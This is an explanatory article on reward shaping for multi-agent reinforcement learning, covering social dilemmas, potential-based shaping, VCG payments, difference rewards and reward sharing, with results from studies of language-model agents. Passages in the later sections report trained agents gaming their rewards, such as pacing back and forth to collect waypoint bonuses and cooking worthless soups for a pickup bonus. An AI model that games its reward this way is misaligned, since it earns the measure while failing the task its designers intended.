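# Incentive-compatible reward shaping: changing rewards so that self-interested learning agents tell the truth and cooperate

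## Why self-interested learners fail to cooperate, and what a changed reward can fix

Incentive-compatible reward shaping is a family of methods for training several learning agents together, in which a designer adds to or subtracts from the agents' rewards so that each gets the most reward by being honest or cooperating. The agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to receive more. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, studies which rules lead self-interested parties to a good joint result. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of mechanisms that sustain cooperation among language model agents, traces research on cooperation between artificial agents back to the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in 1980. The players in those tournaments were short programs, whereas many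 of today's agents are language models that may act for different people or firms.

### A game with several learners

The usual model is the Markov game, defined here roughly as in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023). At each step the world is in some state and every agent picks an action. The state and the actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. In the partially observable version, each agent sees only a private observation of the state. Its policy maps what it has seen and done so far to probabilities over actions, and learning shifts those probabilities towards actions that have brought more reward. A joint policy π consists of one policy for each agent. Jᵢ(π) is agent i's expected total reward under π, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ and γ is the discount factor.

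Whether self-interested agents cooperate depends largely on how their rewards relate. They may all receive the same reward, as a team does, or their rewards may sum to zero, as in chess. Most situations of interest lie in between and are called mixed-motive. Du and colleagues give the example of a football team whose players also earn money for each goal they score. The money may lead a player to shoot when passing would make a team goal more likely, so an added reward can create a conflict as well as remove one.

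A self-interested learner is an agent trained to increase its own Jᵢ, whatever happens to the others. Its best response is the policy that earns it the most, given what the others do. A joint policy π* is an equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium, in full) when every agent is playing a best response:

Jᵢ(π*) ≥ Jᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ,

where π*₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except i. When agents hold private information the condition becomes stricter. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium an agent's behaviour must be a best response for each thing it might privately know, given its beliefs about what the others know.

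Welfare is the sum of all agents' original rewards, W(π) = J₁(π) + … + Jₙ(π), and the global optimum is the joint policy with the highest welfare. (Du and colleagues use the average, which ranks joint policies in the same order.) The global optimum is not necessarily an equilibrium.

A reward scheme is incentive-compatible when honest or intended behaviour is a best response under it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a standard example, the auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and the best rival bid is 7. Bidding 10 wins the item with a surplus of 3. Bidding 12 gives the same surplus, and bidding 5 loses the item. Honesty is optimal whatever the rivals bid, which is an unusually strong guarantee. A weaker kind of incentive compatibility holds only while the other agents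 are honest too, so it matters which kind a proof establishes.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell lists the row agent's reward first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent earns 5 by defecting against a cooperator and 3 by cooperating, while against a defector it earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is the best response either way, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, with a welfare of 2. Welfare is 5 if exactly one agent defects and reaches its maximum of 6 if both cooperate, but either agent can then gain 2 by defecting.

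This is the simplest social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by defecting even though all would be better off if they all cooperated. Du and colleagues distinguish two temptations to defect. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator (5 instead of 3), and fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector (0 instead of 1). A reward scheme may remove only one of them.

Repetition can sustain cooperation even without a bonus. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1−γ), while a defection is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1−γ). Garrido-Merchán computes that cooperation is then an equilibrium whenever γ is at least 1/2. But permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, and if the agents are patient enough, almost any feasible pair of average payoffs above 1 each is an equilibrium outcome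 too.

What do learners do in practice? Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models from several families on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the two actions relabelled A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. Each model learned by ordinary reinforcement learning on its own reward. All of them started out earning more than mutual defection pays, and all of them drifted down to it. In a separate comparison, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model earned 1.0 per round without a cooperative term in its training and 2.96 with one. That term changed the learning rule, making each update depend on the other agent's gains as well, and left the rewards alone. (The games had a fixed length. A known last round in principle unravels the threat of punishment, but Piche and colleagues found no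 difference when they trained with random lengths.)

### Conflict of interest and hidden information

Both agents in the dilemma know every payoff, and they still defect because their interests conflict. The same conflict occurs in more complex games. In one game built by Piche and colleagues, two agents divide hats, books and balls, and both can see how much each item is worth to the other. Ordinary training taught them to claim the maximum of everything, including items they barely valued. Two agents that always do this earn 82.5 each per round. Agents trained with the cooperative term earned about 110, or roughly 86% of the best possible score.

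Hidden information causes a different problem, because it can let one agent gain by misleading another. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel developed the classic model, which Garrido-Merchán restates for reinforcement learning. A sender privately sees a number θ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and sends a message. A receiver then picks a number y. The receiver wants y to equal θ and loses the square of the difference. The sender wants y to be a little higher, at θ + b, and loses the square of its own difference. If the receiver believed every message, the sender would exaggerate by b, so a receiver that understands the sender's motives cannot take messages at face value. In equilibrium, the sender can reveal only which of N intervals θ falls in, where N is a whole number satisfying 2bN(N−1) < 1. This allows up to three intervals when b = 0.05 and up to two when b = 0.1. When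 b is 0.25 or more, there is only one interval, so the messages convey no information about θ.

Both sides would do better if the sender were honest, but honesty is not an equilibrium. At b = 0.25, the receiver can do no better than guess 1/2, so its expected loss is about 0.083 and the sender's is about 0.146. If the sender told the truth and the receiver acted on it, the loss would be 0 for the receiver and 0.0625 for the sender.

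The two causes are related, since the sender exaggerates only because its interests differ from the receiver's, but they need different remedies. Another game from Piche and colleagues shows this. Each agent privately receives a rock, paper or scissors hand. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. The best plan is to report hands truthfully and give all the coins to the agent who values them more. Under ordinary training, the agents reported their hands truthfully, so a bonus for truthful reports would have had nothing to correct, but both then claimed all the coins. They earned 27.5 each per round, compared with 49.9 for agents trained on the sum of both rewards.

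In the opposite case, agents' interests already coincide, so aligning their rewards further is useless, and they need a way to share information. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two rescuers with one shared reward must each choose a door, and each has a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both find the victim, −10 if both enter the empty room and −20 if they split up. A planner who saw both signals would average 6. Acting separately, the rescuers can do no better than agree on a door beforehand and ignore their signals, which averages 0. Even a free message channel does not guarantee that they will share what they know. If the messages do not depend on the sender's information, the receiver loses nothing by ignoring them, and if the receiver ignores them, the sender gains nothing by making them informative. This uninformative equilibrium is a persistent problem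 for peer prediction, which rewards a report according to how well it predicts other agents' reports or actions.

Some failures have little to do with either cause, so a poor group result is not always a sign of bad incentives. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of frontier language models, in which each agent served a different user and all shared a resource, with a single coordinator serving every user. When the resource was a budget for computing jobs, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents reached 30% of the best achievable value, while the coordinator reached 64%. The users' requests did compete, but part of the shortfall came from agents that never acted. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. In a second setting, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic. Better instructions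 alone, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

### Four questions to ask of a bonus

Reward shaping means adding a term to an agent's reward during training in order to change what it learns or how fast. In place of its original reward rᵢ, the agent trains on rᵢ + βbᵢ, where bᵢ is the bonus, positive or negative, and the bonus weight β sets its size. Four questions help in judging any such scheme:

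1. Does it leave the welfare of every joint policy unchanged?
2. Does it leave the set of equilibria unchanged?
3. Does it make the global optimum an equilibrium?
4. Do learners reach that equilibrium?

Welfare counts only original rewards, so no bonus can alter it. But the agents' shaped rewards add up to welfare exactly when the bonuses sum to zero across agents. The simplest way to arrange this is a transfer, which takes reward from one agent and gives it to another.

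Keeping the totals the same preserves the best joint policy but does not guarantee that the agents will choose it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, let the bonus be a transfer of β from an agent that defects alone to the agent it exploited, with no payment when both make the same choice. The totals in the four cells stay at 6, 5, 5 and 2 for every value of β, but the equilibria depend on β.

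| Bonus weight β | Lone defector earns | Lone cooperator earns | Equilibrium (without randomising) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | both defect | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | both defect | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | one defects, one cooperates | 5 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | both cooperate | 6 |

Below β = 1 the transfer is too small to matter. Between 1 and 2 it removes fear, because cooperating with a defector now beats defecting, but greed remains, because exploiting a cooperator still earns more than cooperating with one. The agents therefore settle into unequal roles or randomise. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium only when β reaches 2, the size of the original gain from defecting, and it is the sole equilibrium only above 2. Whether the global optimum is an equilibrium depends on what an agent gains by changing its own action while the other agent's action stays fixed. The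 sum of the two agents' rewards doesn't show this gain, and the bonuses leave that sum unchanged because they cancel in every row of the table.

Cooperation can also become stable when the bonuses do not cancel. Garrido-Merchán replaces each agent's reward in the prisoner's dilemma with the sum of both agents' rewards. Each agent then receives 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. This doubles the agents' combined reward for every outcome, which changes the totals but not the ranking of joint policies. The scheme also relies on every agent being trained on the summed reward. In the coin game, agents that Piche and colleagues trained this way earned 17.5 per round against agents trained only on their own rewards, which earned 50.6.

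In a one-shot social dilemma like this one, the global optimum is not an equilibrium, so a bonus that leaves the set of equilibria unchanged cannot make it one. Potential-based shaping, a method for speeding up learning without altering its solutions, adds this kind of bonus. Leaving the equilibria unchanged is desirable only if the original game already has the right one. Any bonus that resolves the dilemma has to change the game, and Garrido-Merchán reasonably argues that whoever uses such a bonus should report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way of solving it.

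Calculating best responses can identify an equilibrium, but it cannot show whether learners will reach it. Learning rules in which each agent ignores the others' payoffs have no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, and where there are several, they may favour a poor one. Garrido-Merchán's example is the stag hunt. Two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who chooses hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone earns 1. Hunting the stag together is the global optimum and an equilibrium, even without a bonus. Yet when the hunters take turns to revise their choices, usually picking the better reply and occasionally making a mistake, they spend nearly all their time on hare once mistakes are rare (99.995% at the lowest noise level in the calculation), because the stag is the better choice only while the partner is reliable.

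## Bonuses that leave every equilibrium in place

Hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium, so hunters who settle on hare need help finding that better outcome, not a different game. A bonus can help, but a careless one creates new ways to earn reward. If an agent gains a point whenever it approaches a goal and loses nothing when it retreats, it may do best by going back and forth. In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential-based shaping, which avoids this problem for a single agent.

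### How the bonus cancels

The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives every state a number, usually a higher one for states that look more promising. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ receives the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor the agent learns with. Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Discounted like any other reward, the bonuses add up to

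[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. This continues to the end of the episode, where two terms are left:

total bonus = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence its starting state, so Φ(s₀) cannot affect its choices. But it can influence where it ends up, so the designer must set the potential of the final state to zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. In an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the last term shrinks to zero by itself. Multiplying Φ by a bonus weight β gives another potential, so the result holds for every β.

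The final state must have a potential of zero, a condition that is easy to miss. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives the example of an agent with two exits. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99. The same problem can arise when a training program cuts episodes off after a fixed number of steps. The state the agent is in at the cutoff counts as final and needs a potential of zero, even if the designer gives that state another potential when it occurs earlier in an episode.

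The bonus must also use the agent's discount factor. If the bonus is Φ(s′) − Φ(s) but the agent discounts at 0.95, the agent keeps 5% of the discounted potential of every state it passes through, so the total depends on its route. *SAT-MARL* (2020), which trained several agents this way, acknowledges that the guarantee no longer applies, although the mismatch made little difference in the one scenario where it was tested.

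### The theorem for several agents

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) extended the result to Markov games. Each agent i may have its own potential Φᵢ. If every bonus has the form above and every potential is zero in terminal states, the shaped game has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the original. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011), published while that paper was under review, contains a parallel proof.

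Devlin and Kudenko's proof is the shorter one, and it uses the cancellation directly. Fix any joint policy π. Every sequence of states it can produce gives agent i the same total bonus, so the agent's expected reward becomes

Jᵢ′(π) = Jᵢ(π) − Φᵢ(s₀).

The bonus subtracts the same constant from both sides of the equilibrium condition, so the set of best responses doesn't change. This holds however many agents receive a bonus. Lu and colleagues instead work state by state. They subtract Φᵢ(s) from the value of each action in state s and show that the results satisfy the equations that define action values in the shaped game.

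Both proofs assume that the agents observe the state. Devlin and Kudenko expect the same argument to work when agents see only part of it, provided the potential depends on what they observe. Their later paper, *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to potentials that change during learning. The terms still cancel if an agent gives back the same amount on leaving a state as it received for entering.

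Lu and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus that depends on the current and next states lacks the potential form, an agent can collect different total bonuses on two routes to the same state. Suppose agent 1 can go from s₁ to s₃ directly or through s₂, and the detour gives Δ more in bonuses. Suppose also that the original game's reward is Δ/2 for the direct route and zero for the detour. The direct route is then better by Δ/2 without the bonus, but the detour is better by Δ/2 with it, so the bonus changes the equilibrium.

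The potential form is therefore necessary only in a limited sense. Any other bonus of this kind changes the equilibria of some game, but it may not change those of a particular game. For example, the transfer in the prisoner's dilemma lacks the potential form, yet at a weight of 0.5 it left mutual defection as the only equilibrium. The potential form matters most to a designer who doesn't know the game well enough to check whether a bonus would change its equilibria.

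### Why it cannot resolve the dilemma but can help the hunters

The theorem implies that mutual defection remains the only equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma under any potential-based bonus. The game has one state and ends after one move, so each agent receives the same bonus, −Φ(s₀), whatever either agent does, and defecting keeps its full advantage. Garrido-Merchán stresses that the potential must depend on the state and not on what the other agents do, which excludes any bonus that rewards one agent for another's success. Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, note the same limit and design incentives that do change the equilibria, such as road tolls.

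The stag hunt has two pure equilibria: both players hunt stag, or both hunt hare. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag gives an average reward of 1 + 3p, which exceeds the reward of 3 for hare only when p is above 2/3. Against a partner who chooses at random, the average for stag is 2.5, so learners that begin by acting at random tend to drift towards hare.

The bonus has no effect in a one-shot stag hunt, for the same reason as in the dilemma, so we use a hunt with two steps. The hunters choose where to go in the first step and collect their reward in the second. Let γ = 1, and let Φ be 10 when both hunters are in the stag's forest and 0 otherwise.

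| Hunter's choice | Partner's choice | Bonus on arrival | Next step, bonus included | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | +10 | 4 − 10 = −6 | 4 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hare | Either | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The totals match the original game, but the learners must learn them from experience. Suppose they use Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward from each action in each state. All estimates start at zero. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next state. The first joint hunt pulls the estimate for "stag" towards 10, because the estimate for the forest does not yet include the coming loss. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, five joint hunts in a row raise the estimate to 3.6, compared with 0.3 without the bonus. It then rises above 4 for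 a while before settling at 4.

If both hunters choose the stag more than two-thirds of the time before the effect wears off, hunting stag is each hunter's best response, so neither has a reason to switch. Otherwise, they return to hunting hare. A potential that is high where both hunt hare pushes them toward hare instead. Neither potential changes the game's equilibria.

Devlin and Kudenko proved a general version of this. Suppose two Q-learners have the same experience and choose actions using only the differences between their estimates. If one receives a potential-based bonus and the other instead starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) in each state, they make the same choices. The bonus therefore works entirely through early exploration, so it is sensitive to details of the learner. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller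 and Kudenko (2025) gave a single agent in a 25-by-25 grid the best potential available, the true value of every state. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates were 0 or 0.01, but it still had not converged after 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1.

### Shaping that raised performance and shaping that lowered it

A bad potential only slows down a single agent that eventually learns the best policy, but it can lead several agents to a worse outcome. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small game in which the first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky branch, the two agents earn 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Coordinating on either action is an equilibrium, and so is taking the safe branch. Failing to coordinate is not, because the first agent could do better by switching to the safe branch.

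Over 100 runs, Q-learners without a bonus reached the best outcome 72% of the time. A potential that rose along the path to coordination increased this to 100%, and one that rose along the path to miscoordination reduced it to 0%. The agents with the second potential all settled on the safe branch rather than learning to miscoordinate. They took about 10,000 episodes to do so, while unshaped agents took 29,000 to reach a stable outcome. Devlin and Kudenko then rewarded another group for entering the same states without ever taking the bonus back, and those agents did learn to miscoordinate.

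Grześ used the same game to show the effect of a non-zero final potential. If the game ends as soon as the agents reach an outcome, and miscoordination has a potential of M, then miscoordination gives a reward of −10 + M. With γ = 1, miscoordination becomes an equilibrium once M reaches 20, even though the bonus looks potential-based.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has cooperative equilibria as well as mutual defection, so shaping can help there too. *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) tested this with Q-learners that remembered one round and played 40,000. The potential came from Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. Only one of the two learners received the bonus. In the last 5,000 rounds, the 25th percentile of its average payoff was 2.25, compared with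 1.51 for an unshaped learner. The medians were nearly identical (2.79 and 2.78), and the 75th percentile was slightly lower with shaping. So the bonus mainly improved runs that would otherwise have gone badly. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the shaped learner defected, as an unshaped one did, and both earned almost 4, the payoff for exploiting a cooperator.

The result also depends on the payoffs. Against Pavlov, a single defection in this game gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, so cooperation is stable for a patient agent. If exploiting a cooperator earns 5, as in the dilemma of the previous section, the gain is 2, and the discounted loss one round later no longer outweighs it. Babes and colleagues note that the agents would then need to remember two rounds to find a suitable cooperative equilibrium.

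In a larger test, *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tried three shaping schemes in KeepAway, a simulated football exercise, and found that they could shorten learning and change the team's final performance. Equilibrium selection is also a problem for language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), pairs of language model agents in a repeated stag hunt settled on hunting hare in 90% of runs and earned 1.30 per step on average. When one agent learned to steer the other's learning, with the rewards unchanged, both hunted the stag and earned about 3.96. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, also left the rewards unchanged and obtained more cooperation in a stag hunt by making each agent's update account for its influence on the other's learning.

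### Learned rewards and event bonuses

Designing a good potential requires knowing which states are promising, and recent methods try to obtain this knowledge automatically. *MARS-RA* (2026) scores how much each agent contributes to a joint task and turns the scores into a changing potential, so that errors in the scores cannot create new equilibria. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces the original reward altogether. It trains a neural network to produce a reward at every step, so that stretches of behaviour that earned more under the original reward also earn more under the new one. The agents learn from the new reward, and the method uses their experience to improve the network.

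Abboud and Gal prove that if the new reward ranks all of an agent's possible trajectories exactly as the old one did, whatever the others do, the equilibria stay the same. The proof works only if the environment is deterministic and the other agents do not randomise. In the stag hunt, for example, raising the reward for hunting stag together from 4 to 100 keeps the outcomes in the same order, and both hunting stag and both hunting hare remain equilibria. But against a partner who chooses at random, the expected reward for hunting stag rises from 2.5 to 50.5, so the best response changes from hare to stag. A potential-based bonus could not change the best response, because it preserves the differences between expected rewards as well as their order. The learners in the experiments do randomise, and the network matches the original ranking only approximately, so the theorem motivates the method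 but does not apply to the experiments.

The experiments show a second difficulty, which is that a method that preserves the best responses to a reward also preserves its loopholes. Agents moved through a grid towards a series of goals, earning a small reward for each waypoint on a planned path, paid out every 20 steps. With 16 agents, ARMS collected a total reward of 2,156, compared with 1,307 for a potential based on distance and 1,213 without shaping. Yet together, the 16 agents trained this way reached only about one goal in every two episodes of 256 steps. They had learned to collect waypoint rewards by stepping back and forth, which the original reward allowed. More exploration during training raised the figure to about eight goals per episode. With 32 agents on unfamiliar maps, ARMS then averaged 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 6.6 for the distance potential and 7.8 without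 shaping.

Most bonuses used in practice have no guarantee of either kind. They pay for an event, such as picking up an object, and never take the payment back. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) examined such bonuses in Overcooked, a cooking game. In one kitchen, a counter separates two chefs, so one has to pass ingredients to the other. The game's built-in bonus pays 5 for picking up a cooked soup, even one that nobody ordered. Agents trained with this bonus delivered 407 soups in 150 episodes. All were worthless, and 386 contained one onion instead of the required three.

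Urgun and Gungor had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rewrite the reward as a program. A fixed diagnostic first replayed recorded situations and measured whether the reward favoured a useless action over standing still. When the model only penalised the useless actions, the agents delivered nothing. They began to deliver valid soups once it also gave both chefs credit for each ingredient placed in the pot. The final program produced an average return of 87.2, compared with 65.6 for a hand-written reward and 37.3 for programs the same model wrote without the diagnostic. With five training runs per reward, the lead over the hand-written reward is uncertain (the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.8 to 50.3).

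A further test gives much clearer evidence that how a bonus is divided matters. Urgun and Gungor kept the total bonus for each ingredient the same but gave all of it to the chef who put the ingredient in the pot. The chef on the other side of the counter, who no longer received any of the bonus, largely stopped passing ingredients. Placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, and the average return fell from about 68 to 0.4.

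## Payments and reward sharing that align each agent with the group

In the last kitchen test, one chef's help still had value, but the other chef received the reward for it. Economists call such an effect on others an externality. The standard remedy is to charge each agent for the harm it does to others, or pay it for the good. An agent whose reward includes the full effect of its actions on the group gains exactly when the group gains. The schemes below apply this idea through rules fixed before training, rather than incentives that change as the agents learn. Unlike potential-based shaping, they are meant to change the equilibria.

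### Charging for harm

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, or VCG, takes its name from three economists who published its parts between 1961 and 1973, and researchers have lately tried it on language model agents. It generalises the second-price auction. A planner has to choose an outcome o, such as who gets which item, and only agent i knows how much each outcome is worth to it. Let vᵢ(o) be that value and v̂ᵢ(o) the value the agent reports. The planner picks the outcome o* with the highest total reported value and charges agent i

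tᵢ = max over o of Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(o) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(o*).

The first term is the most the others could have had without agent i, and the second is what they get now. The difference is the loss that agent i's presence causes them.

Garrido-Merchán works through an auction of two items, A and B. Bidder 1 wants only A, bidder 2 wants only B, and bidder 3 wants both or nothing. The best outcome gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2.

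| Bidder | Value | Others' best without this bidder | Others' value now | Payment | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 for A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 for B | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 for the pair | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

To see why honesty pays, subtract the payment from agent i's true value for the outcome:

vᵢ(o*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(o*) − max over o of Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(o).

The last term depends only on the others' reports, so agent i cannot influence it. The first two terms add up to the group's total value, counting agent i's true value and everyone else's reports. Agent i wants the planner to make that total as large as possible, and the planner does this if agent i reports its true value. Truth-telling is therefore a best response to whatever the others report, honest or not, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. In the example, bidder 1 loses A with any report below 4 and wins it with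 any report above 4, paying 4 however high the report is.

Dominance here means that honesty never does worse than a lie, so bad equilibria are still possible. Suppose bidder 3 reports 100 for the pair and the other two report 0. Bidder 3 gets both items for free. Bidder 1 could win A only by reporting more than 100 and paying 100, so it has no reason to change, and neither does bidder 2. Welfare is 9 instead of 11. Learners that reached this equilibrium would have little reason to leave it, because every report from 0 up to 100 earns bidder 1 the same surplus of zero.

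The payments also take money out of the group. The winners receive items worth 11 and pay 7, so the bidders together keep 4. Returning the revenue to the bidders would keep the money in the group, but it can remove the incentive to be honest. If each bidder received a third of the revenue, bidder 3 would do better to report 10.9 for the pair than its true value of 9. It would still win nothing, but the winners' total payment would rise from 7 to 10.8, and bidder 3's refund would rise from 2.33 to 3.60.

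If the designer can calculate the harm each agent causes, it can charge for that harm without asking agents to report anything. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of drivers choosing between two roads. One always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so all the drivers take it and everyone needs an hour. An even split would cut the average to 45 minutes, and a toll worth x hours on the second road produces that split. Counting the toll, no driver is better off, since half an hour of driving plus a toll worth half an hour is still equivalent to an hour. The whole gain is the toll revenue, which can be refunded equally to all drivers. The refund doesn't affect which road they choose, because with so many drivers no one can noticeably change its size.

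### Credit for what an agent adds

Researchers in multi-agent learning use nearly the same subtraction to solve a different problem. When a team shares one reward, as Du and colleagues explain, that single number cannot distinguish the agent whose action earned it from a teammate who was unhelpful at the same moment. This is the credit assignment problem. The difference reward, which Wolpert and Tumer described in 2001, gives agent i

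Dᵢ(a) = G(a) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where G(a) is the group's reward for the joint action a, and cᵢ is a fixed default action, such as doing nothing. The subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does. When agent i switches to another action, Dᵢ therefore changes by exactly as much as G does, so the best responses are those of a team in which everyone receives G. What improves is the learning signal, because the subtraction can remove much of the variation that teammates cause. COMA, a learning algorithm from 2018, builds the same subtraction into each policy update.

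If G is welfare, the difference reward also resolves the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the default action is to defect. Cooperating with a cooperator raises welfare from 5 to 6, so it earns 1. Cooperating with a defector raises welfare from 2 to 5, so it earns 3. Defecting always earns 0, so cooperation is dominant.

In the auction, bidder 1's surplus under VCG resembles a difference reward. The surplus of 2 is the total value with that bidder present (11) minus the best total without it (9). However, VCG lets the others reorganise after the agent leaves, while the difference reward holds their actions fixed. Garrido-Merchán treats the VCG payment and the difference reward as one formula, with absence as the default action, which is nearly right except for this difference. If bidder 1 left and the others kept what they had, their value would stay at 5 and bidder 1 would pay nothing. Every bidder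 would then exaggerate to win items for free. VCG needs the reorganised comparison because what the others receive depends on bidder 1's own report.

VCG gets self-interested agents to reveal private information, and it assumes that they care about the payments. The difference reward is for agents whose rewards the designer already controls, and it assumes that the designer can measure the group's reward and work out what it would have been if an agent had acted differently. This is easy with a payoff table. In a long game, a different action also changes what happens later, so the designer needs a simulator or a learned estimate.

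Difference rewards don't always add up to the team's output. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two workers produce 4 each alone and a third produces 1. Any two working together produce an extra 3, and all three together produce an extra 5, so the full team produces 14. Without one of the stronger workers the output would be 8, and without the weakest it would be 11. The difference rewards are therefore 6, 6 and 3, which sum to 15 rather than 14.

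The Shapley value removes the discrepancy by averaging what each worker adds over every order in which the team could assemble. It gives 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67, which sum to 14. But each extra agent doubles the number of combinations to evaluate. An agent's credit is also less closely tied to the group's interest, because part of it depends on how the agent performs when teammates are missing. For example, if one of two agents takes an action that raises what it produces alone by 3 but lowers what the pair produces by 2, its Shapley credit rises by 0.5.

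### Sharing rewards

Reward sharing keeps the total constant by construction. Each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent i ends up with

rᵢ′ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, an agent then earns the following.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 | 0 + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 5s |
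| **Defect** | 5s + 0 = 5s | s + (1 − s) = 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5s, or s ≤ 3/5. Against a defector, the condition is 5 − 5s ≥ 1, or s ≤ 4/5. Cooperation is therefore dominant when s ≤ 3/5, although at exactly 3/5 an agent is indifferent if the other cooperates. As s falls from 1, the incentive to defect against a defector (fear) disappears at 4/5, and the incentive to defect against a cooperator (greed) disappears at 3/5.

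These thresholds are the same as those for the earlier transfer from a lone defector to its victim, with β = 5(1 − s), because two agents with equal rewards swap equal amounts and only a lone defector loses anything on balance. In practice, the agents only have to agree on what fraction of their rewards to share, and nobody has to define or detect defection.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, call the largest such fraction the self-interest level of a game, written s*. A high level means that agents need only a small stake in each other's success. The level of a social dilemma is never below 1/n, because at s = 1/n every agent receives an equal share of the total and so wants the total to be as large as possible. (Their definition of a dilemma requires that each act of cooperation raises welfare, as it does in the running example.)

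Their own prisoner's dilemma has slightly different payoffs. Defecting gives an agent 1, and cooperating gives the other agent 3, so s* = 3/4. When the benefit of 3 is spread over a larger group, s* becomes 3/(n + 2), which is 3/5 with three agents, 1/4 with ten and about 0.03 with a hundred. An agent still gives up 1 by cooperating, but each beneficiary gains so little that it has little to give back, so agents in a large group have to share almost all their rewards.

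Unequal sharing can avoid this when each agent affects only a few others. Suppose three players stand in a circle, and cooperating gives 3 to the next player and nothing to the third. The cooperator gives up 1 unit of reward, of which it would have kept a fraction s. Under equal sharing, it receives only half of what the beneficiary passes on, so cooperating benefits it when 3(1 − s)/2 ≥ s, or s ≤ 3/5. If the beneficiary passes everything it shares to the player who helped it, the condition becomes 3(1 − s) ≥ s, or s ≤ 3/4. This limit stays the same however large the circle grows. Willis and colleagues define the general self-interest level, g*, as the highest limit on s that any pattern of sharing can achieve. In a larger network where influence halves with each step of distance, g* approaches 3/7 as the network grows, and players then need to share only with their immediate neighbours.

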